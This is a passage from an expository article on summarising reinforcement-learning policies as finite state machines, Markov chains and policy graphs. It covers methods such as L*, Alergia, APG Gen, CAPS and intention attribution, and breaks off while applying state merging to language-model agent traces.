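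### Six Atari games

For Atari video games nobody knew the correct machine in advance. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
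| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |

In the three-state machine for Pong, each observation leads to the same next state regardless of the current state. Koul and colleagues concluded that this policy maps observations to actions without using its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway each have only one observation symbol, so their actions don't depend on what is on the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, a pattern that is hard to notice by watching it play.

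The machines for Space Invaders and Breakout scored well below the networks they were extracted from. Koul and colleagues traced the gap to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the games. They didn't work out what the individual states and observations meant in any of the six games.

### Does the smallest machine explain the policy?

Two of the same researchers later argued that minimisation makes that last task harder. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) looked at the screens that lead into a single state of a minimal machine and found that they showed quite different situations. Minimisation merges states whenever the logic allows it, whether or not a person would consider them similar.

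They simplify the full machine without changing its decisions. A chain of states with no branches becomes one arrow labelled with its length. Parallel arrows between the same two states become one arrow. If the recorded run passes through a loop only once, they unroll it, because the loop makes the machine appear to decide when to leave. They also collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. This leaves the *decision points*, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. One machine for Bowling had 630 states and 552 observations but only five decision points.

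The next step, *functional pruning*, tests whether those decisions matter. It removes one branch at a time, forces the machine to take the most common branch instead, and restores the removed branch only if the score falls by more than a set tolerance. In Pong, the reduced machine had one decision point, reached once per round, that led into one of three loops. The screens that triggered different loops were almost identical, and they differed because the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds. Pruning left a single loop, and the score stayed at 21.

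In all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied, pruning removed every decision point from the machines without lowering their scores. One machine for Space Invaders lost 102 decision points. Each of these policies can therefore do as well by playing a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. However, the pruned machine no longer describes the network, which does react to differences in what it observes. Pruning shows only that these reactions bring no extra reward.

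This finding appears to contradict the earlier one about Pong, where the policy seemed to use only the screen and no memory. Both can be true because these versions of the games contain no randomness. The same actions always produce the same screens at the same time steps, so the recordings fit a policy that responds to the screen and one that follows a fixed schedule equally well. In one of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines, no state had more than one successor. Most of the 141,327 cells in its table (383 states times 369 observations) were probably empty, which gives the minimisation procedure many ways to merge states. A machine extracted from such recordings cannot show how the network would react to an unfamiliar screen.

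Tasks with random starting positions are more informative. For balancing a pole on a cart, pruning reduced one machine from six decision points to two, which had a clear meaning. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. In a moon-landing task, pruning only reduced the decision points from 249 to 230, so the observations matter there. The minimal machine for this policy had only 19 states, but it scored 147 on average, against 205 for the full machine, probably because new starting positions led to combinations missing from the table.

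When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari games, different runs shared some states, but most did not overlap. They suggest that the method's rounding or reductions may need improvement, or that the network may store many separate action sequences and follow whichever fits best. In the second case, there is no compact machine to find.

In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) faced a similar excess of states with a simulated underwater platform that must hold its position against currents stronger than its thrusters. They kept only the machine states that the controller visited under many different patterns of current, discarding those specific to a single pattern, so the remaining machine describes what the controller does in common across conditions. In about 70% of test runs, the controller cycled between some of these key states, each of which corresponded to thrust at its limit. This cycling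 resembles a known engineering method for systems that often run at full power.

### Learning the machine by asking questions

A different approach is to query the network. The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a finite state machine from two types of question. A *membership query* asks for the correct output on a given string. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, for a string on which it fails (a counterexample).

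*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, illustrates L* with a machine that accepts a string if it contains an even number of a's and an even number of b's. This is grammar 5 with different letters. The empty string is accepted, while "a" and "b" are both rejected. L* therefore proposes a machine with two states and puts "a" and "b" in the same one. The proposal rejects "bb", which is a counterexample. It shows that "a" and "b" are not equivalent, because adding a "b" leads to acceptance after "b" but not after "a". With three states, the machine wrongly accepts "aba". This second counterexample separates "a" from "ab", and the result is correct:

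| String so far | Add nothing | Add "b" | Add "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | reject | accept |
| b | reject | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | reject | reject |

Each row is a machine state, and the columns are the experiments that distinguish the states. Any longer string has the same row as one of these four. The method applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem by treating two strings as the same state until some continuation gives different results.

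Learning a state machine is much easier when the algorithm can ask questions than when it only has examples. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest machine consistent with a fixed set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. L*, which asks questions, needs time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

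A network can answer membership queries directly, but not equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query by comparing the L* machine with a second, rougher machine built from the network's hidden states. At first, the rough machine treats all hidden states as one. The procedure explores both machines in parallel until they classify a string differently, then runs the network on that string. If the L* machine was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough machine was wrong, the procedure splits one of its states in two and restarts the comparison. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the L* machine and the network classify differently, and every state in the final L* machine is there because some concrete input requires it.

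This took under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars. In a larger test, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on 54 randomly generated machines and recovered the exact original in 36 cases.

The most useful results came from networks that seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the procedure found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. Another network learned to check whether brackets balance, which no finite state machine can do for unlimited nesting. Each counterexample let L* handle one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight, and one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

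The email network also shows where the method fails. L* assumes that all answers come from some finite state machine, so it adds states to reproduce every irregularity. After about three minutes, it had proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

These networks only accept or reject, whereas a policy chooses among several actions. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* removes this obstacle by extending L* to machines with an output in every state. Two problems remain for a policy such as the delivery robot's. L* needs a short list of observation symbols, so someone must first discretise the camera images. It also queries the policy on arbitrary sequences, including impossible ones, such as a parcel vanishing mid-corridor. Training never covered these cases, so the machine may gain extra states just to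 reproduce the policy's erratic actions in them.

### Merging recorded histories

Merging similar histories can produce a machine from recordings alone, without querying the network. The best-known algorithm that does this is Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994. It first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, with one node for every distinct beginning of a run and a count of what happened next. It then merges nodes whose recorded futures are similar, which turns the tree into a machine with loops.

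Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel and a full battery, and its network now chooses actions with some randomness. The table shows, for three nodes of the tree, what the robot did when the next observation was "nobody nearby".

| Node | History so far | Times observed | Drove on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nobody nearby | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| B | person nearby | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| C | person nearby, then nobody | 40 | 34 (85%) |

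Alergia treats two shares p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ observations, as compatible if

|p₁ − p₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The right-hand side is the Hoeffding bound, a limit on how much two samples from the same source are likely to differ, and α sets how strict the test is. With α = 0.05, the square root is about 1.36. For A and C, the difference is 0.05 and the bound is 0.35, so they are compatible. For A and B, the difference is 0.80 and the bound is 0.33, so they stay separate.

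*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) allows two nodes to merge only if they have the same label and pass the test for every type of next step. All pairs of nodes that follow must pass too. If A and C pass, the merged node records driving on in 124 of 140 cases. The arrow from B to C then leads back to A, and the machine has two nodes, "nobody on the last step" and "person on the last step".

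This is a *Mealy machine*, in which the action depends on the current observation as well as on the memory node. It has fewer nodes than the robot's Moore machine because the observation includes the battery and the parcel, so it doesn't need separate states for Fetch, Deliver and Charge.

Alergia merges two nodes unless the data show that they differ. If the robot had met a person only twice and waited afterwards both times, the difference between A and B would be 0.90, which is below the bound of 1.10. Alergia would then merge the two nodes, and the machine would no longer show the robot's extra wait as a separate behaviour. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) points out that a more tolerant test merges more nodes and leaves fewer states.

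Software now offers several variants. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) presents a library that includes IOAlergia, which can handle recordings in which the same input has different outcomes, unlike the older algorithm RPNI. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes a possible weakness in the original Alergia, which tests each pair of nodes independently. This can prevent merges and make the machine larger than necessary. A likelihood-ratio test avoids this by judging the whole merge at once.

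*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) applied state merging to recurrent networks and obtained faithful machines for all seven Tomita grammars. Extraction needed fewer examples if training had continued after the network was perfect. The paper suggests that further training pulls the hidden states for the same situation closer together. Researchers have since applied state merging to the logs of language-model agents.

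### Controllers for partially observable tasks

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extracted machines from recurrent policies for much larger tasks. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation, not the full state. Their system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network with PPO, extracts a Mealy machine with random choices (a *finite-state controller*), and calculates the controller's exact expected reward in a known model of the task. This calculation is impractical for the network itself, so they estimated the network's expected reward by simulation.

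They compared two ways of extracting the controller from the same million or so recorded steps: Alergia with a different statistical test, and SIG, their development of the quantized bottleneck. They criticise the original bottleneck because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, its memory cannot change at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. SIG instead has a fixed number of memory nodes and outputs a probability for each one. During training, the Gumbel softmax approximation replaces the random choice of a node with a smooth function, so that ordinary training methods work. Feeding in every pair of node and observation and recording the resulting probabilities then gives the controller.

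The table compares both types of controller with SAYNT, a leading planner that works from the model without a neural network. Higher values are better. The values for the last three tasks are probabilities of success.

| Task | Possible observations | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
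| network-3-8-20 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The controllers lost little of the network's value and beat the planner on five of the seven tasks. Three memory nodes were evidently enough to reproduce most of the networks' performance. But Hudák and colleagues had set three as the maximum, so the number doesn't measure how much memory the networks used.

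Even a controller with three nodes can be hard for a person to read, because it needs an entry for every pair of node and observation. That is 66 entries for the maze but about 474,000 for evade-n17. The results also measure reward, not how often the controller and the network choose the same action, so a controller could match the network's value while behaving differently. This is acceptable for Hudák and colleagues, who want a controller with a verified value, but it limits what a reader can learn about the network from the controller.

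In a harder setting, one controller must handle a whole family of tasks and is scored by its value in the worst one. With 3,200 variants of a drone task, both extraction methods averaged 0.59, while RFPG, the best existing method, reached 0.01. RFPG was still better on the two smallest problems. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. The gap closed when Hudák and colleagues trained the same imitating network with continuous memory instead of discrete nodes, so the loss came from the limit on memory rather than poor imitation.

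### What theory rules out

None of these methods can prove in general that the extracted machine matches the network. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they are equivalent. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proved the same for a network and a finite state machine. Both results concern networks that assign probabilities to strings.

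Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof uses the fact that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program. For a given program, they construct a network that runs one step of it per symbol. While the program runs, the network gives the same probabilities as a machine with one state. If the program stops, the probabilities change. An algorithm that could decide whether the network and the machine are equivalent could therefore also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

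A network on a real computer has limited precision, so it is technically already a finite state machine. But a hidden state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, too many to list in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that, even for strings of limited length and networks of limited precision, it is NP-hard to determine whether the probabilities assigned by a network and a state machine ever differ by more than a given amount.

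These are worst-case results, so a proof may still be possible for a particular network. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) came close to one in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small recurrent models to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid, using recordings of an expert program's actions but not its internal states. After training on additions of at most three digits, the models correctly added numbers with 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite controllers and proved that these carry out the expert's algorithm exactly for inputs of any length. This proof is manageable because it compares two finite machines. To extend it to the trained models, they had to assume that the models remain stable on arbitrarily long inputs, which their tests support but do not prove. The proof also relied on having the expert program for comparison, and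 no correct machine is known for most trained policies.

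## How are recorded runs summarised as a Markov chain or policy graph?

A Markov chain or policy graph, unlike a state machine, also covers how the agent's surroundings respond. Once every recorded state is assigned to a node, building the graph is a simple matter of counting how often each node follows each other node. The hard part is deciding which states to group into the same node. A bad grouping can produce a graph with sequences of events that never happen, even if every count is correct.

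### Splitting states by action and value

Topin and Veloso build their Abstract Policy Graphs with the APG Gen algorithm. It needs the original policy, its value function V, a list of yes-or-no features describing each state, and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The transitions may be left over from training, when the agent still behaved differently, so the algorithm discards any whose action the finished policy would not take.

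APG Gen first divides the states by action. For the delivery robot, this gives one group each for fetching, delivering, charging and waiting. A group may still contain very different situations, so the algorithm calculates how important each feature f is within each group c:

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is false and true, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values V of those states. Suppose the "deliver" group has 100 states. The robot is on the recipient's floor in 50 of them, with an average value of 9, and on a different floor in the other 50, with an average value of 5. Ignoring the sign, the importance of this feature is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2.

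The algorithm finds the feature with the highest importance in any group, splits that group on the feature, and recalculates the importances in the two resulting groups. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold ε. The final groups are the nodes, and the splits that produced a node describe it, for example "delivers, on the recipient's floor".

The probability of an edge is the share of transitions from its source node that end in its target node. If 160 of 200 transitions from one node lead to another, the edge between them has a probability of 80%. An extra node represents the end of a run.

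Topin and Veloso use V because states with similar values probably have similar futures. They set ε to the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, reasoning that a feature with an importance below ε should change the value by less than ε. The formula does not guarantee this. Since √(p₀ × p₁) is at most ½, the difference in average value is at least twice the importance. If the feature is true in only 1% of the group, the difference is about ten times the importance. With ε = 1, a node could therefore contain a small set of states whose average value differs from that of the rest by 9.

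The formula can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the value is 9 when exactly one of two features is true and 5 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The average value is then 7 whether a given feature is true or false, so both features have an importance of zero and the algorithm does not split the group. CART has the same weakness on the XOR task.

### Results in PrereqWorld

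Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task. The agent must make a particular item, which requires other items, and making something usually uses up its ingredients. The agent loses one point per step until the final item exists. In a small example, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and item 3 requires item 4. Starting from nothing, the best order is 4, 3, 4, 1, because making item 3 uses up the first item 4.

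The state records which items the agent has, so m items give 2ᵐ combinations. In one graph for eight items, a node covered all states in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and its action was to make item 1. This matched the rules of that instance, which required exactly those two items to make item 1, so a person could check the policy against the task.

Most of the tests used 15 items, which give 32,768 combinations. The method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time with transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time with transitions from 80% of them. Topin and Veloso think the remaining errors come from the greedy order of the splits.

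They also used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when the task had no randomness. When ingredients sometimes survived by chance, accuracy declined steadily but never sharply as the number of steps increased.

The most encouraging result was that the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion. Topin and Veloso suggest that graph size depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. However, the task already had clean yes-or-no features, and the policies and value functions came from value iteration, an exact planning method. The experiments therefore did not test how well the method handles a neural network's irregular choices or its errors in estimating V.

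### A path that never occurs

Topin and Veloso make the *Markov assumption* that the next node depends only on the current one. This assumption can fail when a node merges states with different futures.

Suppose the delivery robot takes solvents from the store to the laboratory in half of its runs, and lunches from the kitchen to the canteen in the other half. Both routes use the same corridor, where the robot's action is "drive on" with either load. If the two destinations are equally far away and earn the same reward, V is also the same, so APG Gen would put both situations in one node. Half of that node's transitions would lead to the laboratory and half to the canteen.

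| Path | Share of actual runs | Share according to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Store → corridor → laboratory | 50% | 25% |
| Store → corridor → canteen | 0% | 25% |
| Kitchen → corridor → canteen | 50% | 25% |
| Kitchen → corridor → laboratory | 0% | 25% |

Every edge in this graph comes from real transitions and has the correct probability. The false paths appear only when a reader follows two edges in a row. A safety reviewer who does this might worry that the robot takes solvents into the canteen, although it never does.

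The graph could also mislead in the opposite direction. A robot that took every load to the wrong place, solvents to the canteen and lunches to the laboratory, would produce the same nodes, edges and probabilities.

### When merging is exact

Merging states does no harm if the chain is *lumpable*. This means that for any two nodes A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

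Σ P(t | s) = Σ P(t | s′) for all states s and s′ in A, where each sum runs over all states t in B

Here P(t | s) is the probability of moving from s to t under the policy. If the condition holds for every pair of nodes, the sequence of nodes is a Markov chain for any starting state, and all its path probabilities are exact.

Only the total probability of reaching each node has to match. Suppose the laboratory node covers two rooms. One state leads to the first room with probability 30% and to the second with 20%, while another state leads to them with 10% and 40%. Both states reach the laboratory node with probability 50%, so they satisfy the condition for that node. The corridor fails the condition because the probability of reaching the laboratory is 100% with solvents and 0% with lunches.

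A policy graph must also represent the actions accurately. It does so if, within each node, all states have the same action probabilities and, for each action, the same total probability of moving to each other node.

Splitting the corridor node by load removes the false paths, but the node before it may then need splitting too. If the robot enters the corridor through a lobby, for example, the lobby node now leads to two different corridor nodes, so it must also be split. Repeating this until the condition holds everywhere gives an exact graph, but it may have almost as many nodes as there were states.

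Recordings give only estimates of the probabilities, so they cannot confirm that the condition holds exactly, but they can show that it is violated. For 1,000 recorded runs, the graph implies about 250 trips from the store through the corridor to the canteen, but the runs would contain none.

If the condition fails, the edge probabilities also depend on where the recordings came from, because each one is an average over states, weighted by how often each state appears in the data. Transitions left over from training may include many from states the finished policy seldom visits, which shifts the average.

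### Asking questions of a predicate graph

Hayes and Shah form nodes directly from predicates, which a person usually chooses. The method needs no value function and also works for hand-written controllers.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) adapts their three queries and sets them out as algorithms.

**What will you do when X?** Here X is a set of nodes, such as all those in which the robot is carrying a parcel. The answer averages the action probabilities over these nodes, weighted by how often the agent visits each one:

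P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) P(s) ÷ Σ P(s), where both sums run over the nodes s in X

Suppose 80% of the robot's steps with a parcel are in a node where it delivers 90% of the time, and 20% are in a node where it always waits. The algorithm then gives "deliver" a probability of 72%. If the recordings contain no node in X, the algorithm uses the nearest recorded nodes, measured by how many predicates differ. If none is close enough, it gives every action the same probability, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the agent acts at random.

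To answer **"When do you do *a*?"**, the algorithm lists the nodes where action *a* is the most common. Hayes and Shah shorten the list with the Quine–McCluskey method, which simplifies logical formulas. The delivery robot waits in four nodes, one for each combination of battery and parcel states, and the method reduces these to "when a person is nearby".

To answer "Why did you not do *a* in state *s*?", the algorithm looks for similar nodes where *a* is the most common action and reports which predicates differ. For example, if the robot is carrying a parcel but waiting for someone to pass, the most similar node where "deliver" is the most common action differs only in that nobody is nearby.

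This last answer compares recorded situations and does not test what caused the action. It can also be hard to interpret. The 2024 paper gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two agents make and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. An agent holding a dish went left, and the query was why it had not gone up. The algorithm returned a similar state in which the agent went up and the nearest soup was in that direction. A person can infer that the agent heads for the soup, but the paper says that the output itself is arguably not an explanation.

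Overcooked also shows how quickly the number of possible nodes grows. The paper describes each state with ten variables, each with four to eight possible values. That allows 37,324,800 combinations, far more than 1,500 recorded games can cover.

The paper compares two kinds of graph by using each to control an agent. One keeps only the most common action in each node, and the other keeps all the action probabilities. In two kitchens, agents that always took the most common action consistently beat the original agents. In a kitchen with narrow corridors they failed, while agents that used the probabilities scored almost as well as the originals. The paper recommends keeping the probabilities for explanation, since the original policy may depend on the less common actions.

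Running the graph as a controller can also show that it merges states that should be separate. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) applied Hayes and Shah's ten predicates to balancing a pole on a cart. The answers to the queries could seem sensible, but an agent that acted on the graph often dropped the pole or left the track. The predicates covered a pole that was upright, falling or returning to upright, but not one that was leaning and stationary, so a stationary pole leaning left had the same description as one leaning right. With two more predicates for these cases, the graph's agent succeeded in 78.2% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the original networks.

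### Desires and intentions

These queries explain an action by the circumstances in which it occurs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that people usually want to know an action's purpose, so they add goals to the graph. They define a *desire* d as a set of nodes S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire when taken in those nodes. For the desire to deliver soup in Overcooked, S_d contains the nodes in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and a_d is "interact".

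A person proposes the desires, and the graph provides a first test of each one. P(S_d) is the share of time the agent could fulfil the desire immediately, and P(a_d | S_d) is how often it does so when it can. If P(a_d | S_d) is zero, the agent evidently does not have that desire.

The *intention* I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in node s will go on to fulfil the desire. It is a sum over all paths p from s to a node in S_d:

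I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last node of p)

The algorithm works backwards from S_d and ignores contributions below a small cut-off, usually 0.0001, because loops can make the number of paths infinite.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor with a parcel. It has an 80% chance of reaching the recipient's desk, where it hands over the parcel 95% of the time and otherwise gives up. In the other 20% of cases, it has to recharge first. After recharging, it returns to the corridor half of the time, and otherwise another robot takes over the parcel. The intention to deliver is then 0.95 at the desk, and the other two values follow from

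I(corridor) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × I(charger)

I(charger) = 0.5 × I(corridor)

The solutions are about 0.84 for the corridor and 0.42 for the charger.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention to the agent only if I_d(s) reaches a *commitment threshold* C. With C = 0.5, the robot intends to deliver while it is in the corridor but not while it is charging. Raising C increases *reliability*, the average value of I_d while the agent has an attributed intention, but lowers *interpretability*, the share of time in which the agent has one.

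Intentions allow three further queries. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire above the threshold. "How will you do it?" follows the graph by moving to the successor with the highest intention at each step. "Why did you do a?" returns the expected change in intention:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

This change is often uninformative. Outside S_d, I_d(s) is already the average over everything the agent does next, so if the agent always takes the same action in a node, the expected change is zero. The algorithm then reports how likely the action was to raise the intention and by how much. In the corridor, for example, driving on has an 80% chance of raising it from 0.84 to 0.95.

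The Overcooked tests used three desires: delivering soup, adding an onion to a pot that already has one, and putting the first onion in an empty pot. With C = 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also had high reliability, but it had attributed intentions less than 0.1% of the time, so the two measures need to be read together.

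The method also revealed an agent that had not learned its task. The agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires, and its team scored respectably because its partner did all the work.

Periods when an agent has no attributed intention can also be informative. In one game, such a period lasted from about step 200 to step 280. Both pots contained soup, and the agent needed a plate that its partner was not passing over the counter. Later it stood near the serving area holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. The graph did not include this situation, and the agent got stuck trying to pick up the onion.

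False paths also affect intentions. In the graph with the merged corridor, the intention to unload in the canteen is 0.5 when the robot leaves the store with solvents, although the true probability is zero. With C = 0.5, the robot would count as intending to take solvents to the canteen. The reliability figure would not reveal the mistake, because it comes from the same graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore recommend tracking intentions through individual runs and investigating those that the agent does not fulfil. They list wrongly merged states as one possible cause.

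They also show that a common measure of graph quality can give the wrong merge a better score. In their example, an agent at a traffic light earns a reward for going up on green, which is rare, and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it chooses at random between the three directions other than up. Merging yellow with red does not affect the agent's reward, but merging yellow with green lowers it, because a copy of the agent would then go up on green only about one time in ten. Yet the harmful merge has the lower *action entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the action is given the node, because it keeps the frequent random choices on red in a separate node and the rare green light has little weight in the average.

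### Clustering first and naming later

With Hayes and Shah's method, a missing predicate makes the graph wrong. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by forming the nodes before using any predicates. It records fewer than 500 steps and groups the states with an algorithm called CLTree. CLTree adds artificial points spread evenly over the space of possible states, then grows a decision tree that separates the real points from the artificial ones. Regions where real points are concentrated become clusters. The data for each state include the agent's action and the state's value, so that states in the same cluster are more likely to have similar actions and values.

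Cutting the tree at different heights gives graphs of different sizes. CAPS chooses the height with the lowest total of three terms:

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes

The constant α sets the penalty for size. The value error is the average squared difference between a node's mean value V(c) and the discounted average value of its successors, γ Σ P(c → c′) V(c′). This formula omits the reward on the current step, so even an exact graph has some error when steps carry rewards. The score also fails to detect false paths like those through the merged corridor, because both loads have the same value there and the average over the two destinations is correct.

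CAPS then labels the nodes with predicates. Hayes and Shah's method includes a predicate in a description only if it is true in every state being described, so a single unusual state can exclude it. McCalmon and colleagues found that this rule often left nothing to report. CAPS includes a predicate if it is true in more than a set share of the node's states, and it joins predicates with "and" or "or" depending on how strongly they are correlated. The labels are therefore more informative, but they can be false for some states in the node.

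The resulting graph can show an unintuitive strategy. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up to the goal on the right. The CAPS graph shows it switching between actions at the bottom to build speed. Once it is high on the left slope, it usually stops accelerating and coasts to the goal.

CAPS marks that node on the left slope as critical. For stochastic policies, "critical" means being among the 10% of nodes with the lowest action entropy. Like VIPER's substitutes for Q-values, action entropy does not measure how much worse a wrong action would make the outcome. Because the cutoff is a percentage, some nodes are always marked critical, even in a task where no mistake matters much.

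Abstract-Train-Abstract, the method in *ATA* (2025), changes the training as well as the clustering. It trains the policy on abstract states, then clusters these so that all states in a cluster have the same action. This design is based on an empirical finding that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity. The method achieved up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, with competitive rewards. But it cannot explain a network already trained in the usual way, because the graph describes a policy trained to be easy to summarise.

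Training on coarse states can also lower performance, depending on the task. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) tested three levels of detail. The coarsest was enough for swinging up a pendulum, but performance on Mountain Car and pole balancing was better with finer states.

### Several agents without a shared clock

When each agent in a team has its own policy and sees only its own surroundings, a separate graph for each agent does not show how they work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise such teams with a graph in which each node represents a completed task and lists the agents that completed it. An arrow means one task came before another.

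Suppose robot 1 clears a door and then helps lift a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps lift the same beam. The diagram has arrows from "door" to "beam" and from "fire" to "beam", but none between "door" and "fire", because neither robot's record shows which came first. The algorithm adds one agent's task sequence at a time, merges shared tasks, and removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

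Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram is correct, meaning that no path contradicts the order in which any agent completed its tasks, and complete, meaning that every agent's full sequence of tasks appears on some path. False paths like those in the corridor example cannot arise, because each diagram covers a single run rather than averaging over several.

The disadvantage is that one diagram gives little information about the next run. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as a forecast, but in a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. They report that a diagram had about 8 nodes on average, compared with 534 for a set of separate CAPS-style graphs. This difference is partly due to the separate graphs covering all 100 runs.

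This version of the "when" query distinguishes certain conditions, which are tasks that must come first, from possible conditions, which are tasks that may have to come first. In a warehouse simulation with four agents and 19 tasks, the agents worked so independently that the answers contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

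## Can the behaviour of language-model agents be summarised this way?

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which developers call the harness. When the model writes a message containing a tool call, such as a database lookup or a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The agent's state is therefore the whole conversation so far, along with any files and databases its tools can reach. Its action can be any text, whereas an Atari agent chooses from a short list of button presses.

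The policy is also stochastic, because the model samples its words from a probability distribution. Two runs of the same task can diverge at the first message and never take the same course again. *Automata from Agent Traces* covers 2,000 recorded runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. Even with each message reduced to one of 24 symbols, 82% of the runs had a unique sequence.

Many of the models are closed, so an outsider usually has only the traces, without access to hidden states to compress or a value function to split on. L* needs answers to queries that logs cannot provide. Logs also contain no examples of what the agent would never do, and E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough, in general, to identify the rule behind them. Standard algorithms fail on such data. EDSM merges everything into a single state that permits any sequence, while RPNI merges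 so little that its machine for SWE-agent still had 59,510 states when the algorithm ran out of time.

### From messages to states

*Automata from Agent Traces* avoids both outcomes with a fixed merging rule:

1. Replace every message with an *activity*. If the message calls a tool, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise the rules look for an action tag or a command, and failing that they record only who wrote the message and what type of content it has.
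2. Arrange the resulting sequences in a prefix tree, the kind of tree that Alergia also starts from.
3. Merge all nodes that have the same last activity, and add up their transition counts.
4. Delete every transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Suppose an airline's agent often handles cancellations like this: customer message → look up booking → tool result → agent reply → customer message → cancel booking → tool result → agent reply. In the first reply, the agent asks the customer to confirm, and the customer does so in the next message. The prefix tree for this sequence has nine nodes, one for the start and one for each step. Merging the nodes that share an activity leaves six states, one for the start and one for each of the five different activities.

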